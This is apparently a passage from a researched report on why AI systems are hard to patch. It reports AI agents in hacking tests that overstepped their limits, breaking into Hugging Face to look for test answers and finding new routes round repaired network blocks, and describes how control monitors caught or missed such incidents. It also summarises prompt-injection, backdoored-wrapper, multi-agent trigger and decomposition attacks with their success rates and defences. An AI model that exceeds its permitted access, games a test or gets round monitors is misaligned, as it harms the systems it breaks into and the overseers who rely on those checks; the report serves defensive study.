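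Most of the agents' effort went into tasks that may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) found that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Most already had the text they needed but expected the grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

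JFrog could patch the flaws in Artifactory without taking away anything users need, but the July repairs lasted about a day before the agents found another way through. Restricting what the agents could write would also have barely affected their work, since they needed Artifactory only to install packages. Their persistence is harder to remove, because a model that gives up early would be safer in an impossible test but less useful on a difficult, legitimate task.

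Both companies have therefore changed the test environments as well as the models. Anthropic's rules for outside testers, published on 31 August, require them to:

- block internet access by default and verify this before every test;
- have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, and fix what it finds;
- check that the task is solvable in principle;
- state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access;
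- monitor the model throughout and end the test if it exceeds those limits.

Some tests need internet access, so Anthropic allows exceptions when it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. It also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run. OpenAI is moving to more isolated sandboxes and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and it accepts that its stricter controls slow research.

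Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. The system that supervises Claude Code's autonomous actions would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated as true.

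### When an unsafe default counts as a vulnerability

The maker of a product is usually the first to decide whether a reported behaviour is a vulnerability. People who find a flaw in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) report it to the project's maintainers, and GitHub assigns a CVE where one is due. The project's security policy counts injection bugs and sandbox escapes as vulnerabilities, but lists some behaviours as intentional. According to the policy, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. That is reasonable for a program the user chose to start, but it doesn't settle OX's complaint, which was about outsiders choosing which program starts.

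CVEs went to the products that gave outsiders this choice, not to the function they all used. LeMay and colleagues' distinction between insecure settings and misuse helps to explain why. LangFlow could require a login before accepting a command, and legitimate users would lose almost nothing, so its open settings page was a vulnerability by any ordinary standard. The SDK's ability to launch programs is a feature that local MCP servers can't work without. The lack of a warning or a "dangerous mode" falls between a vulnerability and a feature. Adding one would take developers a little work and wouldn't burden users, so OX has a good case that the default was unsafe, even though Anthropic is right that launching a program is not itself a flaw.

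Whether a behaviour is treated as a vulnerability can depend on whether the user has to confirm it. According to OX, several code editors and coding agents were exposed to the same kind of attack, but only Windsurf required no action by the user, and it received a CVE. Cursor's developers replied that their product's behaviour was by design because the user has to accept the change. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the November 2025 rule similarly attributed the problem to applications that run commands without showing them to the user. Confirmation is a weak safeguard, however, if users don't understand what they are accepting.

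Decisions about which weaknesses receive an identifier aren't always easy to reconcile. The news site Forkast describes a weakness in Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725, in which a poisoned configuration file gives an attacker a lasting foothold. Miasma also persisted through configuration files but received no identifier. The Model Context Protocol project's security group still lists among its topics whether a change to an approved tool should count as a new version, a reason to ask the user again or a security event.

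Procedures for dealing with a model's behaviour are even less established. JFrog received reports about specific flaws in Artifactory, but Anthropic cannot fix recklessness in a model by correcting a line of code. Anthropic classified its own incidents, then revised the classification within two months. It has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, access to its staff and to records from beyond the period of the incidents, so that METR can reach its own judgement.

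## Harm from combining parts that look safe alone

A reviewer can check every part of an AI system, find nothing wrong, and still miss harm that arises only when the parts work together. EchoLeak depended on such a combination, since the stolen data left through a Teams service that was working properly. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) gives a simpler example with two skills for agents. A backup skill leaves credentials in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public clipboard service, because its author assumed the folder held only diagnostic files. A prompt injection can then publish the credentials by making the agent run the backup skill followed by the debugging skill.

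Neither author in that example meant any harm, but attackers can create such combinations on purpose. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes an attacker who searches for harmless skills that together carry out a chosen malicious task. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), the attacker instead makes a small edit to each of several skills, and the edits do harm only when the skills run together.

### A wrapper and its settings file

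A wrapper is code that builds a model's prompt and formats its reply. It often reads a settings file, which holds values but no code. Developers commonly copy both from a public demo, even when they get the model from a trusted source. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested an attack that uses these two files and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

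The attacker hides a short marker in the wrapper and puts two values in the settings file. One value is a keyed hash of the marker, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. The other is an ordinary hash of the wrapper. After the model answers, the wrapper recomputes both values and compares them with the settings file. It changes the answer only if both match, which makes the condition a logical AND:

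| Marker matches the settings file | Wrapper matches the settings file | Answer the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Unchanged |
| Yes | No | Unchanged |
| No | Yes | Unchanged |
| Yes | Yes | Altered |

The researchers also built versions with a readable trigger in only one of the files. These versions also altered the answers, but a reviewer could easily spot the trigger.

The tests covered fifteen models, including Llama, Qwen, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a harmless stand-in for real damage, the wrapper added a banner to the answer. The wrapper's check made no errors and added less than 0.5% to the average response time. The banner was visible in 90 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, because formatting or filtering sometimes removed it. Accuracy on most standard tests barely changed (on one, it fell from 91.3% to 90.8%), so a drop in quality would not have exposed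 the attack.

The researchers then measured how often the altered output remained visible with various defences in place:

| Defence | Altered output still visible |
|---|---|
| None | 90–100% |
| Scanner for the settings file | 71–80% |
| Scanner for the wrapper | 69–78% |
| PromptShield, a filter for prompts and outputs | 66–76% |
| Signing that leaves out both files | 73–82% |
| Signing that covers both files | Blocked in principle |
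| TIF-BAH, the researchers' own defence | Blocked |

The scanners are probably less useful than these figures suggest. Signing lets users confirm who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot affect files that it leaves out. The attack's success still fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in that test, so something else in the setup must have caused the drop. The scanners and the filter lowered success by only two to eight points beyond that.

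TIF-BAH hashes the wrapper as it runs and blocks it if the hash differs from that of a trusted copy. It also logs which wrapper handled each answer. In the researchers' deployment, it stopped the attack, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and increased response time by less than 0.5%. But someone has to supply the hash of a clean wrapper. If the attacker wrote the only version, TIF-BAH would let it run. A malicious publisher could likewise sign both files.

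### How far this differs from ordinary malicious code

The attack is mostly ordinary malicious code. The wrapper program contains both the comparison and the instruction to change the answer. A careful reviewer would ask why formatting code looks for a hidden marker, computes a keyed hash and then rewrites the reply. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that conditional code like this is neither new nor unique to AI. They argue that the AI-specific risk arises because developers verify the weights but regard wrappers as minor, and users attribute the wrapper's behaviour to the model. That is a good reason to review wrappers, but it doesn't make this a new kind of vulnerability.

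The perfect activation rate shows only that a program correctly checked whether all its conditions were met. Repeating the test with fifteen models adds little, because the wrapper acts after the model has answered. The researchers also uploaded a demo to Hugging Face and GitHub without triggering a security warning, but the demo only added harmless text, so a malware scanner had little to detect.

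The secret key is a practical obstacle for the attacker because neither file contains it. It has to reach the victim's system in some other way, for example through an environment variable. Publishing the two files is therefore not enough to activate the attack, and an attacker who can also place a secret on the victim's system may have simpler ways to do damage.

The second file makes the behaviour harder to reproduce. It holds two hashes, which look like ordinary integrity checks. A tester who runs the wrapper with a different settings file will see only normal answers. The same happens if the tester adds a line of code to log the wrapper's activity, because the edit changes the wrapper's hash. If the key was already in place, an attacker could also publish an inactive wrapper and switch it on later by changing only the settings file.

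All this weakens tests that run the wrapper, but someone who reads the code can still find and delete the hidden condition, as with the malicious code in LiteLLM.

### A user's query and a remote agent's template

The condition is harder to find when no program states it. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied systems in which one agent splits a request into parts and sends them to other agents. Suppose a user asks for flights, a rewards balance and a hotel. An attacker has added hidden text to the prompt template of the agent that handles accounts, and the part of the request about rewards contains a trigger phrase. The attack works only if the phrase reaches that agent and the model then responds to the combined text. The researchers approximate the chance of success as:

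P(success) ≈ P(phrase reaches the altered agent) × P(template then works)

If the phrase arrives 80% of the time and the template then works 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about 72% of the time. The attacker controls both the user's query and the template. To attack an innocent user, the attacker would have to persuade that user to include the phrase.

The researchers tested three small open models with the agents connected in three ways. The attack's average success rate across these arrangements was 23 to 33%, depending on the model. It rose to 60 to 65% after they optimised where the phrase and the template were placed and how strongly the phrase attracted a request to the altered agent. With GPT-5-mini, increasing that attraction raised the success rate from 22% to 73%. The phrase or the template alone activated the attack in at most 5% of GPT-5-mini trials. In one arrangement with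 Mistral-7B, however, the template alone activated it half the time, so the parts were not always harmless on their own.

The increase with GPT-5-mini depends heavily on the simulated router, the program that decides which agent gets each part of a request. The researchers could set how strongly the router reacted to the phrase, but a real attacker would have to find wording that had this effect on a real router. An attack counted as successful if the altered agent printed a fixed marker, whether or not it could have done any damage.

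Guardrail models, which inspect one message at a time, became much worse at detecting the attack once it was optimised. Limiting the agents to approved tools lowered the attack's success rate with GPT-5-mini from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the text it needed lowered it to 58%. Success meant printing a marker, which requires no tool, so the 62% figure doesn't show how much real damage the tool limit would prevent.

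Replacing the altered template would remove the cause. But the remote agent may belong to another company, and the firm that uses it may be unable to read its template.

### Misusing combinations of safe models

Whole models can also be combined to cause harm, even when nobody alters them. Developers usually test whether a model can do harm by itself. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed why this is not enough in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that accepts many of them but often lacks the skill to carry them out.

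In one experiment, the capable model wrote secure code for a task such as handling file uploads. The weaker model then added a vulnerability, which is much easier than writing the whole program. To produce hacking scripts, the weaker model invented three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the capable model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples. The capable model never received a harmful request, so its safety training did not fail.

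| Task | Models | Best result from either model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted vulnerability | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Code with a planted vulnerability | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images of people doing yoga | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 12% | 54% |

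The best-known gain, from about 3% to 43%, is one of the largest. Mistral 7B alone succeeded in about a quarter of the coding tasks, so it was hardly safe to begin with. Language models wrote the coding and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a stronger model in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, which used fifty harmful multiple-choice questions about biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and scored 1.3%, which is worse than guessing. The score rose to 45% when a small open model split each question into harmless-looking ones, sent those to GPT-5 and combined the answers. Training the small model to split questions better, and letting it ask more of them, raised the score to 51%. Answering multiple-choice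 questions is far from building a working weapon, and the researchers treated agreement among three strong models as the correct answer.

A developer can't patch GPT-5 to stop this without making it refuse ordinary biology questions, but the developer can look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30, and judges them together. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.86 at telling attackers from ordinary users, compared with 0.71 when the same model judged requests separately. An attacker could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless requests.

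The monitor also has to link requests that come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who split a task across accounts that the provider can't connect. If ordinary users' requests also arrive through accounts that look new and unrelated, the provider can't tell these users from attackers, and stronger protection necessarily blocks more ordinary users.

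### Why component checks do not scale to combinations

Jones and colleagues point out that each new model creates many new combinations, so a developer would have to keep reassessing a model after its release. A simple count shows how quickly this work grows. In a system with 20 components, the numbers of pairs and triples are:

pairs = (20 × 19) / 2 = 190

triples = (20 × 19 × 18) / 6 = 1,140

A system with 20 components has 1,048,555 possible combinations of two or more. If each check took one minute, checking the components separately would take 20 minutes. Checking all the pairs would take just over three hours, all the triples 19 hours, and all the combinations about two years. Adding one component would create 20 new pairs and 190 new triples. Updating an existing component would mean rechecking the 19 pairs and 171 triples that include it.

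Most combinations are harmless, and many components never exchange data, so the number of combinations indicates how much checking may be needed, not how much danger there is. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many combinations in a real registry carry a risk. Of 1,520 skills taken from ClawHub, 651 passed the paper's rules individually. The rules covered ten risky sets of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. A skill with only one of these two abilities passed, but an agent with both kinds of skill could read a private file and send it out.

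The 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic scan flagged 47,075 of them, or 22%. Some pairs matched several rules, so there were 78,878 matches in total. A person then reviewed 200 matches with help from two language models. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 18% of the matches were real risks, or about 14,400 in the registry. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 27%.

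Defenders don't always need to test every pair. Wang and colleagues also built a tool that lists the abilities of all the skills a user has installed and checks the whole list against the ten rules in less than a millisecond. If the full list breaks none of the rules, no smaller group of those skills can break one either. But useful collections will usually fail. In the scan, 70.5% of the skills could send data over the network and 45.6% could read files, so ten skills chosen at random would have a more than 99% chance of including both abilities. The tool also can't detect dangers that its rules don't describe.

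A risky pair of skills does harm only if the agent uses them harmfully. In another test, the researchers asked six models to download and run a script, and changed only which skills the models had. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 12 with an unrelated pair and 11 with a risky pair. The risky pair didn't make the models more willing to carry out the request, although it could give a real agent the abilities needed to do so.

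## The cases compared: what patching repaired and what it left

Uninstalling one skill from a risky pair would stop the leak, but the user would lose a skill they had installed on purpose. Many, but not all, of the earlier cases involve a similar loss. The table applies the repair test to all of them. EchoLeak has two rows, one for the route that carried the data out and one for prompt injection itself. "Hosted" means a provider runs the model and customers use it over the internet.

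| Case | Can anyone locate the fault? | Can they remove it without loss? | Can they show the fix works? | Can it reach every copy? | Does it undo past harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly; cached copies can remain | No; stolen keys still work |
| Model files that run code | Yes | Mostly; some models need their own code | Yes | Only where people upgrade | No; the code has already run |
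| Poisoned training data | Only by finding the documents | Yes, by retraining | Partly | If hosted | No |
| Backdoored weights | Rarely | Partly | Not without the trigger | If hosted | No |
| Malicious skills and tools | Yes, once someone notices | Yes | Yes | No; installed copies remain | No; passwords and emails are gone |
| EchoLeak: the route out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EchoLeak: prompt injection | Yes, in the design | No | Only for attacks tried | If hosted | No |
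| MCP's launch function | Yes | No; local servers need it | Yes, in each application | One application at a time | No |
| Miasma's project files | Yes | The files, yes; automatic commands, no | Yes, for the files | No; altered settings remain | No; stolen credentials still work |
| Espionage through Claude Code | No faulty component | No; honest testers need the same skills | Only for misuse the provider recognises | If hosted | No; the spies keep the data |
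| Hacking tests: network access | Yes | Yes | Partly; agents found another route | Yes | No |
| Hacking tests: reckless models | Partly | Not reliably | Only for situations tested | If hosted | No |
| Hidden condition in a wrapper | Yes, by reading the code | Yes | Yes | No; people copy the files | No |
| Safe parts that combine badly | No single faulty part | Rarely | Only for combinations tested | No | No |

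The rows on poisoned data, backdoored weights and wrappers rest on experiments, so their last column describes what a successful attack would leave behind.

### Removing a fault or making it harder to exploit

Patching worked best where a person had written the faulty part as explicit instructions and no user wanted what it did. The theft code in LiteLLM and Copilot's incomplete link filter both meet these conditions, and engineers could find and correct them. Retraining can in principle also remove the effect of poisoned data, if someone finds the documents and pays for the retraining.

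Backdoors and MCP's launch function are both hard to patch, but for different reasons. Backdoors have no legitimate use, but no one can reliably find them in a model's weights. The launch function is easy to find, but applications need it to start local servers. Research could make backdoors removable, for example by getting a poisoned model to output its trigger. Research seems unlikely to do the same for the launch function, or for a model's ability to probe a network, because attackers and honest users need the same capability. Developers can only add conditions on its use, such as a login or an identity check.

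Prompt injection is hard to patch because developers can't reliably make a model separate instructions from data, and because users sometimes want the model to follow instructions in what it reads. Training and filters only make attacks less likely to succeed.

The last column contains no "yes" because no software patch, for AI or anything else, undoes past harm. That work falls to incident response. But harm can persist in more places in AI systems, such as an agent's standing instructions or a model merged from a faulty one.

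### RAND's 31 classes

In the RAND study, Alhajjar and colleagues reached a similar view by examining weaknesses instead of incidents. They looked for weaknesses in each stage of a generative AI system, from the training data and tokenization (cutting text into the pieces a model processes) through the model's internal layers to the user interfaces, and arrived at their 31 classes. An advantage of this method is that a weakness can outlast any particular attack. Attackers may find hundreds of phrasings that exploit one weakness. Many catalogues of AI security list attacks instead, and such a list would grow with each new phrasing.

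Most of the 31 classes differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, according to the study. They arise from the data, the model's architecture and the training objective, and they can persist from one version to the next. A new version of a PDF library can leave out the faulty lines, but a new model trained by the same method on similar data will probably have the same weakness. The researchers therefore recommend treating some weaknesses as structural risks and reducing them with safer system designs, limits on what the system may do, and monitoring.

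They rate training data as the riskiest component overall, because poisoned data can affect every deployment of the model. They also find serious weaknesses in retrieval systems and the context window, which holds all the text a model can consider at once, and advise organisations to protect these three parts first.

Attacks so far haven't followed RAND's ranking. The cases that harmed companies or their customers involved a software library, skills, project settings and stolen credentials, while the evidence on poisoned pretraining data and backdoored weights came from experiments. The ranking could still be right, because risk depends on possible damage as well as frequency, and attackers design backdoors to go unnoticed. But a company that rents its model can't inspect the training data, so it would probably gain more in the short term from checking its packages and replacing old keys.

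### What a machine-learning patch costs

Some of RAND's conclusions had appeared four years earlier. In *Securing AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that patches for machine learning are often partial and expensive. Their main example was image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Adding faint noise to a picture can make a classifier misidentify it. The winning entry in a competition to fix this needed additional training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time.

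Cost can prevent a repair even when developers know how to make one. OpenAI discovered a bug that affected GPT-3 and could have corrected the dataset and retrained the model for an estimated $4.6 million, but it decided the bug wasn't serious enough to justify the expense.

A fix can also create a new problem. Lohn and Hoffman describe early evidence that a defence against pictures altered to hide a tank may make it easier to alter pictures so that a tank seems to appear. They conclude that ignoring the patch might sometimes be the best security decision.

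*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) adds that a patch for a model is hard even to define. People usually mean retraining that removes the original vulnerability. Some formal definitions for particular vulnerabilities turned out not to guarantee its removal, and retraining can introduce new weaknesses. The paper describes better prospects for systems made of several parts, where developers can sometimes use familiar measures such as filtering the input.

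Later evidence supports the claim that fixes are partial, but it also shows that they need not greatly reduce performance. The unlearning that Huang and colleagues tested lowered task success by about four percentage points, compared with a 17-point loss of accuracy in the image competition, though the tasks were too different for a precise comparison.

Lohn and Hoffman also considered most attacks on machine learning too unreliable to be very useful outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from image recognition may fail if the system identifies the launcher in a single frame. Their view was reasonable for image classifiers in 2022, but it doesn't fit language-model agents well, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people and needs only one assistant to follow its instructions.

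Cheaper computing would also weaken the CSET argument more than the RAND one. If retraining had cost almost nothing, OpenAI would have had little reason to leave the GPT-3 bug unfixed. The structural weaknesses RAND describes would remain, because retraining by the same method would probably reproduce them.

### Design flaws also persist in ordinary software

One objection is that these comparisons make conventional software look easier to patch than it is. Lohn and Hoffman note that fixes for the processor weaknesses Spectre and Meltdown arrived slowly and made computers slower. During the WannaCry attack of 2017, Britain's National Health Service was particularly exposed because it relied on old Windows XP computers that had no patch for a known flaw. RAND's researchers themselves compare AI vulnerabilities to architectural weaknesses in traditional computing.

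The objection defeats any claim that software is patchable and AI is not, but it is weaker against the claim that AI has more of these problems. The hospitals' difficulty was old equipment, and newer versions of Windows could receive the fix. A company worried about prompt injection may get a lower failure rate from a newer model, but it will still have the problem. Spectre is a closer parallel because it exploits a technique that processors use to run faster. But security teams can treat Spectre as an exception to their normal patching, while RAND considers many of its 31 classes only partly patchable.

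### Updating a hosted model for everyone

Providers of hosted models have an advantage over most software makers because they can make updates centrally, as Microsoft did to repair EchoLeak. They can also apply filters and ban accounts centrally, so they can respond quickly to an attack they have just recognised.

This makes it much easier to reach every copy of a hosted model, but it doesn't find the fault or show that a fix works, and EchoLeak still took months to repair.

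Customised models make even central updates harder to check. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face and adapts to that face over time. A deceptive picture might unlock one phone but have no effect on another that started with the same model. Security teams normally identify vulnerable software by its version number, but they couldn't identify the vulnerable phones that way. A provider that offers customised models may have to test many variants before it can say a repair worked for everyone.

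### What AI-related CVEs consist of

Another objection is that most known flaws in AI products are ordinary bugs. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, used keywords and a language model to search a database of 330,239 CVEs. It found 6,086 from 2018 to 2025 that directly affected AI systems. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, or 4.4% of that year's new CVEs.

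About half of the 6,086 concerned graphics processors and other AI hardware, including drivers, and most of those were memory errors. The most common type across all AI products was cross-site scripting, with 62 CVEs. It is an old web flaw that lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. Code injection accounted for 45, and unsafe loading of stored objects, the problem with pickle files, for 38. Programmers know how to fix all of these coding flaws.

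The ranking of types is less certain than the totals, because the researchers had the type for only 664 of the 6,086 CVEs, or 11%. Some labels also look wrong. Girnus and colleagues attribute 102 CVEs to MCP servers, with 95 in 2025 and none in 2024. The other seven would have to date from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic didn't release MCP until November 2024.

CVE counts are skewed towards faults that can be fixed. Under the CVE Program's "independently fixable" rule, a model's general tendency to obey injected text is unlikely to get an identifier. Even if most AI-related CVEs are ordinary bugs, that doesn't show that most AI weaknesses are. In addition, RAND counted kinds of weakness, while Trend Micro counted individual flaws. Most kinds of weakness could be unlike ordinary bugs even if most recorded flaws are ordinary bugs.

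The objection still matters in practice, because conventional patching can fix many of the flaws that security teams already know about in their AI software. Perhaps few of these flaws will ever lead to an attack. Expel, a security company, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and puts the risk of exploitation at 4.2%. If that is a share of the CVEs it tracks, it amounts to about 50 of them.

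### The patch wave

AI also helps defenders find flaws in code. Lionel Litty, security chief at Menlo Security, says in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser after finding them with Claude Mythos. The previous Claude model had found 22.

Britain's NCSC expects something similar across the whole software industry. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (May 2026), its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warns that skilled people can use AI to exploit "technical debt", the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains before resilience. He expects a rush of updates as suppliers deal with that backlog.

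Whitehouse advises organisations to update the systems that face the public internet first, then work inwards. He recommends that they turn on automatic updates where they can, preferably ones that don't interrupt service. Where automatic updates aren't available, he advises ranking patches by risk and planning to install them more often. Even so, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* quotes him as saying that "patching alone will not always suffice". Some products are too old to receive updates, so organisations have to replace them or bring them back into support.

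Early in 2026, Girnus and colleagues at Trend Micro predicted 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs for the year, possibly more than 5% of the total. By mid-November, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 CVEs across all products, so 5% would already be more than 5,000. If the forecast for AI products was about right, their share has fallen below 4%, and most of the growth in CVEs has come from other software.

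AI can also write patches, but *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found that some AI-written fixes for issues reported in software projects introduced new vulnerabilities. The vulnerable patches tended to change more files, so reviewers have reason to check patches that change many files more carefully. The study found vulnerable patches for 131 issues with Llama 3.3 but kept only three cases for GPT-5.4 nano. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, though these counts alone don't prove it.

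The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating generative AI's abilities in attack or defence, and that the same input may produce different outputs. One of its policy options is for organisations to validate the output of AI security tools before and during use.

The claim that patching falls short therefore needs to be narrower for ordinary code, where AI can speed up both finding and fixing bugs. Installing the updates may increasingly be the slow part. AI helps less with repairing models. A tool that finds a bug in Firefox can point to lines for a programmer to change. When a tool finds a prompt that a model mishandles, the developer gets another useful example for training or filtering, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to the next prompt.

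### Cataloguing a fault that appears only sometimes

Listing affected and repaired versions in a CVE record is awkward when the same attack succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Suppose an injected instruction works in 3% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. A vendor who tries it ten times will most likely see nothing:

chance of no success = 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

At a 3% success rate, the vendor would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. If retraining halved that rate to 1.5%, a test would need about 1,500 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Even then, it isn't obvious whether to record the new version as repaired.

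Alhajjar and colleagues recommend tests that account for this randomness, including simulations and large-scale trials of a model's behaviour. Some vendors' policies exclude faults that testers can't reproduce consistently, which could rule out a real weakness of this kind.

It can also be unclear who is at fault. If the purchasing assistant forwards a contract because a delivery note contained an instruction to do so, the model's developer could have trained the model to resist such instructions, the firm that built the application could have restricted the mail tool, and the mail provider could have blocked the outside address. Any of these companies could argue that the CVE record should name another's product. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* points out that a base model and its fine-tuned version may belong to different organisations, while a third holds the patent on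 the training method. EchoLeak was simpler because Microsoft controlled the parts that had to be changed.

Reporting rules may not fill this gap. *Position* (2024), a paper on vulnerability disclosure and AI security, criticises the incident-reporting requirement in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act for characterising incidents by their harm and impact rather than their security causes. For example, a regulator could learn that an assistant had leaked contracts without learning which component made the leak possible.

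### Which reports AI vendors accept

Before a flaw can enter any catalogue, someone usually has to report it to a vendor willing to consider it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* sorted 264 AI vendors into three groups based on their policies. It classed 46 (17%) as proactive because they state how they treat AI vulnerabilities or send reports about them to another channel. It classed 115 (44%) as silent because they have some way to report flaws but don't mention AI, and the remaining 103 (39%) as restrictive.

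Only seven of the "restrictive" vendors explicitly reject reports about AI. The researchers could find no channel for reporting any kind of flaw to the other 96. Cursor has patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI, so silence in a policy doesn't necessarily mean refusal. The data runs to August 2025, and policies were changing quickly, so the proportions may have shifted since.

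The table shows how often the vendors' policies included or excluded some common types of report. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as true.

| Type of report | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
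| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most readily accept reports that describe a familiar security failure, such as one customer seeing another's data, so the way a researcher describes a problem may affect whether a vendor accepts it. Vendors are more likely to accept a report that a hidden instruction exposed a customer's files than one that a model can be made to break its rules, even if both rely on similar behaviour.

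Vendors most often excluded a type of report because it had too little demonstrable impact, a reason eight of them gave. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and four considered the risk low. Only two said the problem couldn't be patched. Some exclusions are reasonable. A false answer about history, for example, doesn't compromise anyone's account. But a vendor that waits for proof of impact may not hear about a weakness until someone has found a way to do damage with it.

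The study recommends that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's provider or tell researchers which provider to contact. Lohn and Hoffman would also have disclosures reach users. Disclosure rules mostly aim to inform vendors so that they can write a patch, but if no patch is coming, users need to know what risk they are accepting and how to reduce it. They cite a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", and warn that applying it to machine learning could leave many users unaware of the danger.

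### Reforming the vulnerability database

The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, adds details such as severity scores to CVE records. In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas for modernising the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management and propose four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

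In Trend Micro's data, 2,829 of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs had no severity score and 5,422 had no recorded type. Filling those gaps would help security teams choose which updates to install first during a patch wave.

It wouldn't settle which AI weaknesses belong in the database. RAND recommends clear criteria for that, so that existing systems can include weaknesses specific to AI. For a fault like the 3% attack, a useful record would probably need to give the exact model version, the tools the model could use, and the number of attempts and successes. It would also need to show when an update had reduced a risk without removing it. If the model is hosted, the provider may have replaced the tested version before anyone else can check the result.

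## Limiting damage when a part cannot be trusted

A company can learn about a weak component from a database entry, but the entry is less help when there is no fix to install. The company then has to decide how far to trust the component and arrange the rest of the system so that a wrong decision does limited damage.

### What signatures, provenance records and inventories establish

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file hasn't changed since. A provenance record describes where a component came from and how it was made. Build systems often sign these records, producing what engineers call attestations. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a system.

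| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a key released this exact file | Whether the file is safe, or a thief had the key |
| Provenance record | The inputs and steps, according to whoever signed the record | Whether an attacker controlled those steps |
| AI bill of materials | The parts that the supplier lists | How the parts behave, and what the supplier left out |

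These records would have helped with the LiteLLM attack. A firm with a complete inventory could have looked up which of its applications contained the library. The attackers seem to have bypassed the official build, so an installer that required an attestation from that build would have rejected their versions, if LiteLLM had been publishing attestations.

### Four gaps in the records

The four gaps that Cesarano and Monperrus identify show what such records can't yet provide for AI systems.

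Verifiability means that an outsider can check whether a component is what its maker claims. Their main example is a break-in at a legitimate developer:

1. An attacker takes control of the developer's training cluster and uses it to produce a backdoored model.
2. The developer's systems sign the model and record how they trained it, as they would for any other model.
3. A customer checks the signature and the record, and both are valid.
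4. An auditor repeats the training on clean computers and gets different weights.

As with any retraining, the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Graphics processors add up many partial results in an order that varies from run to run, and they round as they go. The order can therefore change the answer, as it does in ordinary computer arithmetic:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

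Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences grow over millions of steps. The auditor could compare the two models' behaviour instead, but a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

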